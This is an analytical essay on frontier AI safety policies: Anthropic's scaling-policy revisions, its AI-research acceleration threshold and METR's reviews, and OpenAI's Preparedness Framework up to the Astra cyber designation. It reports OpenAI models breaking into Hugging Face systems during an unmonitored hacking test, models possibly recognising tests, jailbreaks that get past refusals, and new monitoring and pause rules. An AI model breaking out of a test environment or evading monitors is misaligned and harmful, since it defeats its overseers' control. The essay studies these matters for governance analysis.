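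The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that anyone who would rather not make a commitment can say they lack the information to choose one. Karnofsky had complained that people treated revisions as betrayals, but Mowshowitz argues that their anger enforced the policy, and that a missed roadmap goal will provoke much less of it. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to treating political will as fixed when Anthropic's leaders could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

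Most of Mowshowitz's criticism concerns trust. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, insisted to a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees said the policy bound Anthropic. People took jobs and gave or withheld support partly on that understanding. Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should pause now merely because it once said it would, and approves of its announcing the change before a crisis. But Mowshowitz thinks that breaking a promise for good reasons is still breaking it, and that Anthropic should now speak of "intending" to do things.

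Mowshowitz reproduces responses from two Anthropic employees. Sam Bowman said that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of them. Drake Thomas called the original approach a bad way to set safety policy, but conceded that many employees, Thomas included, had presented it in 2023 and 2024 as far more ironclad than it was. According to Thomas, the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was.

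The documents support both sides on what Anthropic promised. The company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the small print included an exception for competitors. But it also advertised the pause as the policy's most notable feature. Thomas adds that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, yet the edition Anthropic published that May still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy.

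Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would cause a scandal, while reporting a high risk and explaining the decision to go ahead would attract much less attention. They also say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not keep up, but now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

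Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy to the realistic alternatives. If Anthropic had left the promise in place, it would have either fallen behind by honouring it or had a reason to understate its marginal risk when using the exception. They had never thought an actual pause likely, so in their view the company gave up little and became more candid. Current safeguards stayed in place, and no other developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

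Williams and Freund's remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Anthropic answers that no established organisations exist to do broader reviews. The two reply that a promise to hire such organisations would help create them. They also say Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its roadmap goals or required board approval for models above a certain capability.

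Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, warned that if no threshold is clearly crossed, danger may rise gradually without triggering an alarm. Neither candour nor external review solves this problem. Vaughan described the same drift at NASA.

### Later versions and the November pause

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and not all of the changes favoured the company. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers, which addresses part of Williams and Freund's complaint.

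In version 3.3 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it "significantly" helped an expert team towards a weapon far worse than past catastrophes. Now it must replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter overall. It is clearer, though, because the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which means the threshold will not rise as competitors improve.

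Version 3.4 (8 July) adjusted the research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report. It also narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic had described those readers as a check because they could object if Anthropic redacted too much from the public version.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It grades some of the supporting claims with phrases like "somewhat unlikely" and lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Critics can dispute any of these steps, but Anthropic did not specify in advance any result that would make the argument fail.

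The roadmap contains something closer to a criterion, because Anthropic set the standard and the deadline in advance, although it also judged whether it had met them. In February, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

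The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. The Trust cannot veto a change, Anthropic need not give the public advance notice, and a new criterion can apply to a model whose results the company already has. These rules allowed version 2.2 to take effect eight days before a major launch.

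Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. No rule required the pause. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and hopes to formalise them over time. He still considers a halt to AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about version 3.0 if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, but in early December the pause was only a few days old.

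## What happened when Anthropic neared its AI research threshold?

Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that can do AI research. Over the year that ended with the November pause, the company went from ruling out that it had met this threshold to declaring that it had. Anthropic gives the threshold special weight because AI that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers in the policy arrive sooner. Outsiders know more about this threshold than about most because METR reviewed the reasoning in both of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports and saw unpublished evidence each time.

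### A survey of sixteen people

In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second if it could dramatically speed up progress. By early 2026, tests could no longer show whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had reached even the first threshold.

Anthropic listed the evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report. One set of automated research tasks had a "rule-out" line of 0.6, which the designer of the tasks had chosen by judgment. A model that scored below the line clearly could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. It also came close to the maximum score on most of a second set of research tasks. It did less well on the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, solving about 21 of 45 on average.

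After the model scored 0.613, this test could no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher, though the score did not show that it could. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether, with better tools and three months of work, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the Risk Report, none thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and lacked the information about the company needed to set priorities.

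The staff also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, who reported larger gains. Nobody in the new group thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that its models were still far from automating all its research, but conceded that this was getting harder to show with concrete evaluations.

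METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey much weaker than the summary suggested. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had believed the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but the company followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread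 the question, and because Anthropic did not check their answers, the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers in its earlier experiments had judged this poorly. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent".

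METR's other main objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace a junior researcher could not automate research. METR countered that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it approved the release. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the Risk Report.

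### What counts as doubling

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect the same month, had already replaced the two thresholds with one, for systems that fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic then had to define "dramatically accelerate."

In version 3.4, Anthropic gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its normal rate. This speedup must plausibly be due in large part to AI automating research, and must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

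Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, which gives a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two years at that pace give an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), so a developer that has doubled its rate achieves that in one year. Doubling the yearly scale-up to 18-fold would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

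If computing power still grows threefold, methods have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers have to make three years' worth of discoveries in one. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post written in a personal capacity, that this would take far more than three times the usual labour, because discoveries also depend on experiments, which need computing power. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra roughly guesses that Anthropic would need ten times as much.

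Under the same model, if AI doubles researchers' output, discoveries come about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast, because computing power grows no faster than before. Even if the staff had judged their own productivity correctly, the median answer in the February survey was therefore far below the threshold of doubling progress.

The policy compares today's pace with two baselines. One is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. The other is the pace it would expect now without that contribution. If a is the current pace and h and c are the two baselines, the rule requires

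a ≥ 2h and a ≥ 2c.

Anthropic reworded this part of the policy twice. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it changed how it would apply the threshold, after what it called further discussion, so that the text better matched its intention. In version 3.4, in July, it addressed a case the earlier wording had left unclear, in which AI doubles the pace of progress but the trend shows no acceleration. This would happen if progress without AI would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, and AI kept it at ninefold.

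Anthropic decided that this case should not count because it wanted the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend may continue. The argument is sound as long as the two effects stay in balance. However, AI already accounts for half the progress in the example, and a company that depended on it that much would have good reason to worry about the next generation of models.

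The new wording took effect on 8 July. The next Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, so Anthropic applied a week-old criterion to models it already had. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not met the threshold. Its leading indicators, early signs of faster progress, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before. It was fairly sure that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing.

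The private version of the Risk Report gave a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR published its assessment of this reasoning in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

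METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low and considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not.

A factor of 1.97 is "less than a factor of 2." In the policy's example, a factor of 2 means an 81-fold scale-up in a year and a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold one, a difference far too small to measure reliably. Anthropic had a reason to say which side of the threshold it was on, because the threshold was in its policy. But for readers trying to judge the danger, the distance from the threshold and the uncertainty mattered more.

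The numerical threshold did make the understatement visible. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for dramatic acceleration, it could have written in August that progress was faster but not dramatically so, and METR would have had nothing to check that claim against. Because Anthropic had set a threshold of two, METR could go back to the figures and show how close they were to it.

The numerical threshold did not produce agreement. Even with access to private evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers could say only which way they leaned. They still had to choose an indicator and a baseline, and decide how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI.

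The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. Under version 2.0 of the policy, staff had to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, and 1.97 is close to 2. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so the doubt in August favoured carrying on as before.

### How fast was Anthropic going by October?

METR's second November publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a later period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

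Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

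The table converts these factors into yearly scale-ups, using the policy's ninefold example as the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Scale-up in one year |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 9-fold |
| METR's index estimate for all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Bottom of METR's interval for Anthropic | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| METR's main index estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 65-fold |
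| The indicator in the August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Top of METR's interval for Anthropic | 2.8 | 470-fold |

This interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include or how to analyse them. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, it got factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. A developer free to choose among them after seeing the results could have reported a factor on either side of the threshold. METR published the whole range, which is the remedy Simmons and colleagues recommended to psychologists.

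The estimate depended on which models were included, and the public had seen only some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, when the first Mythos model arrived, and otherwise steady progress. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change of pace more likely. However, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look bigger than it was.

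METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, but it called this judgment substantially uncertain and found no consensus among Anthropic's staff.

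Under these estimates, whether Anthropic has doubled its pace depends on which of the policy's two baselines is used. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so Anthropic would have doubled its historical pace but reached only about 1.7 times the pace it would have had without AI. Cotra, who paraphrases the rule as a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Someone who applied both comparisons strictly could accept all of METR's central estimates and conclude that it had not.

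In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In Cotra's simple model, 12 times as much labour would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, before accounting for the growing difficulty of new discoveries. The polls therefore roughly fit METR's estimate, but METR treated them as very loose evidence and had already warned in the spring about trusting people's impressions of their own productivity.

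Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. McCandlish also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

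### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic declared in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

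On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not on measurements of current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

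In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. It also said that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The card and the filing can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

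The words "or expect" made the November determination possible, and there is a good reason to have them in the policy. A benchmark can show that progress has accelerated only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so if Anthropic waited for a clear trend, the warning would come after the work it was supposed to govern. But a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share, and the filing does not identify the models Anthropic has in mind or specify how much acceleration it expects from them.

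This holistic judgment made the company more cautious than its measurements required. Anthropic could have kept citing an indicator just under two, or the model that had not met the threshold. The criterion still helped, because it provided a specific proposition that the executives could accept or reject and investors could look up. Without it, the filing might have contained only a general warning that AI was speeding up research.

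Meeting the threshold had few automatic consequences. Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do at that point, including ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company also plans systematic assessments of its models' behaviour and Risk Reports with external review. It recommends much more to the industry, such as making a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

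The policy's wording is also awkward when the threshold is treated as met because of expected future models. The policy requires external review only for "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic has concluded cross the threshold, so a determination about future models does not bring any existing model under the rule. Read literally, the rule would not yet have applied on 10 November, although by then Anthropic had voluntarily given METR more access than METR had expected.

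The promises to delay are slightly broader, since they cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But each promise also depends on what Anthropic's competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know this.

### The pause on general release

Anthropic announced its pause twenty days after the determination. Eadicicco reported that the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models. Models already available to the public are not new releases, and "general release" does not normally include internal use or access for a few selected customers.

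The threshold did not require the steps Anthropic announced, and Amodei described them as voluntary. They were narrower than the delay Anthropic promises if it is safely ahead of its competitors, which would cover both development and deployment. They also fit the proposal for legislation in Amodei's essay, which is based on five principles. These include testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The essay presents Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following these principles before any law requires it.

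Anthropic therefore paused as a matter of judgment, which its policy allowed. In the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when none of its commitments applies. Determining that the threshold had been met may have made the decision easier, since Anthropic had just told investors that it expected dramatic acceleration and could hardly call a pause alarmist. But Amodei had called for a slower pace earlier in the autumn, before that determination, so the pause might have happened without it.

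A pre-committed response would have had to specify what stops and what must be true before it resumes. The pause's stated purpose, to let safety and security measures "keep up", is reasonable but does not define when they have caught up. Executives with a finished model and impatient customers could come to believe that the measures have caught up. A written condition for resuming, such as a strong argument against the specific risks in the policy, would make it easier to recognise if the pause ended too early.

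The pause also addresses only part of the danger the threshold covers. Withholding a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it and gives the company time to improve its filters, but recursive self-improvement happens inside the company. Unless Anthropic also limits its own research use of unreleased models, those models can still help build their successors during the pause.

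## How did OpenAI's criteria change from 2023 to 2026?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. It issued a second version in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Release depended on a risk rating under the first version and on a judgment about safeguards under the second. The second version also required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the highest danger level until it had worked out what protections the model needed. OpenAI had to apply this requirement in the summer of 2026, when a model called Astra reached the highest level in cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause without ever having had to keep it.

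### How a rating became a decision

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. Staff would rate a model low, medium, high or critical for each. In cybersecurity, a "medium" model made skilled hackers much faster at key tasks, for instance by halving the time needed. A "high" model could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems by itself. A "critical" model could do this across all software, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal.

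Each model received two ratings per category. For the pre-mitigation rating, testers removed the safety measures and trained the model for the misuse in question, to see the worst it could do. For the post-mitigation rating, they repeated the tests with the safety measures in place.

| Rating in any one category | Consequence |
|---|---|
| "High" or "critical" before mitigation | OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model |
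| "High" after mitigation | No release, but development may continue |
| "Critical" after mitigation | No release, and no development except to improve safety |

OpenAI could release a model rated "high" for biological weapons without its safety measures and "medium" with them, once it had protected the model against theft. If the same model was still rated "high" for persuasion with its safety measures, OpenAI could not release it, whatever its ratings in other categories.

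A Preparedness team ran the tests and sent monthly reports to the company's leadership, its board and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group assessed each case and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then made the decision, which the board could overrule. Leadership could also act without the group, so the group could not block a decision by delaying it.

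Under these rules, executives could not release a "high" model on the grounds that its benefits outweighed the risk. But they had the final word on changes to the ratings, so they could still decide that the model was only "medium". OpenAI had fixed the consequence of each rating in advance but mostly did not specify how to arrive at one. It described its thresholds as speculative and left the choice of tests for later.

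Early readers liked the rules OpenAI had fixed in advance. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised OpenAI for making release and development depend on test results "in a prespecified way". Its author later withdrew most of the praise because the thresholds seemed too high. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's testing schedule to Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to retest whenever effective compute doubled, whereas Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase, by which point a dangerous ability might already have emerged.

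The post-mitigation rating could depend mostly on how hard testers tried to get around the safeguards, a weakness that neither review discussed at length. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions, and OpenAI trains it to refuse 95 percent of them. When testers ask the questions plainly, it answers four correctly and looks harmless. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past half of the refusals, it answers 42. OpenAI had meant to look for the worst known case for this rating too, but by 2025 it called the method "flawed".

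### What version 2 changed

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which the company said had played no part in its work. A model now reaches High if it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and Critical if it creates a kind of severe harm with no real precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

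| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity, four types of weapon, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | A post-mitigation rating of "medium" or lower | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| At the critical level | Develop further only if safeguards bring the rating down to "high" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
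| Outside checks | Qualified third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties run tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives several reasons for the rewrite. OpenAI could now improve models without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. It also expected safety to depend increasingly on safeguards, because models would soon be capable enough to do severe harm without them.

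To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, staff first run automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. The advisory group may then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an expert attempt to misuse the model. The decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In Koessler and colleagues' terms, the score informs the decision but does not determine it.

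If the model is at High, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and the safeguard against each. They must also choose how to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for better safeguards. Leadership again makes the decision, "including accepting any residual risks".

This is a better way to examine safeguards than asking a model dangerous questions and counting the refusals. But OpenAI never defines how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized. British nuclear operators use a similarly vague phrase, "as low as reasonably practicable", but they also have a numerical limit on the risk of death and decades of court rulings. OpenAI's standard depends only on the confidence of the advisory group, which leadership appoints. Leadership was supposed to consult the board about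 those appointments in 2023, but version 2 drops that step. Version 2 also omits the Preparedness team and its monthly reports from its list of responsibilities.

OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and raised it in biology. In cybersecurity, a model no longer had to find flaws across "all software projects", only in many well-defended critical systems. In biology, being able to help anyone make a known weapon had been enough in 2023, but version 2 reserves Critical for highly dangerous new threats and for models that can complete the whole process without people. The High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so it does not rise as AI improves.

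OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is much higher than Anthropic's. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace, which in its example means an 81-fold scale-up in a year. At five times the normal pace, the scale-up would be about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold long before it met OpenAI's speed criterion.

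OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. It now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. There is a case for this, since if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate. But version 2 would not block the release of a model as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", someone able to swing an election, as the 2023 framework would have done.

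### If a rival releases first

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and have information to support that claim.

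OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. In the formula for added risk, N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, the rival's model raises p₀, the chance that an attack succeeds without OpenAI's model. Suppose attackers succeed 1 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time with an unguarded model. If a rival already offers such a model to everyone, p₀ is 6 percent, and the added risk from a second one is zero.

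The argument depends on the two models being interchangeable. If OpenAI's model is slightly better, releasing it without safeguards could raise each attempt's chance of success from 6 to 8 percent. Version 2 does not specify whether that is a "meaningful" increase, and OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival can still allow a large reduction in protection. If OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 60 percent, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 70 percent and still keep the promise. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the level for all of them. This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. Anthropic ruled out this reasoning until 2026. It now lets a Risk Report rely heavily on it only if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve. OpenAI's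 clause requires no such approval, although a board committee oversees leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them.

Still, the clause is a form of pre-commitment, because OpenAI wrote down beforehand how it would respond to a careless rival, while a company with no such clause could relax its safeguards quietly.

Under Version 2, a competitor's behaviour can also change an ordinary release decision without the public notice that the clause requires. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and their safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it released Astra.

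### Astra reaches Critical

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

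Astra had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the rest. This followed Version 2's rule that staff should start on safeguards when a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. OpenAI's uncertainty led it to be more cautious, as Anthropic's had in May 2025.

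Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also described a new monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

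The 30-minute rule is a good example of a fixed criterion because it specifies the event, the deadline and the consequence. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before restarting the largest run, but the post did not define that condition as exactly.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of the company's main safety document, most of which dated from 2023.

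OpenAI declared on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of a well-defended operating system administrator rights.

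OpenAI used its judgment carefully here. The old test was saturated and possibly leaked, so a rule based on its score would have been useless. The threshold also refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and the published examples came from one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have disputed whether those two counted as "many".

Two days after the designation, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this restriction would also hinder legitimate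 efforts to fix vulnerabilities.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The table sets version 2's provisions for Critical models beside what OpenAI did in August and September.

| What version 2 provides | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of its new security requirements and held back its largest run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training |
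| OpenAI "expects" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, and released Astra before finishing it |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Isolated Astra from the internet and other systems, encrypted saved copies, monitored all use with tools, and made new versions pass alignment tests before staff could use them |
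| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release | Trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added misuse filters and monitoring, and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities |

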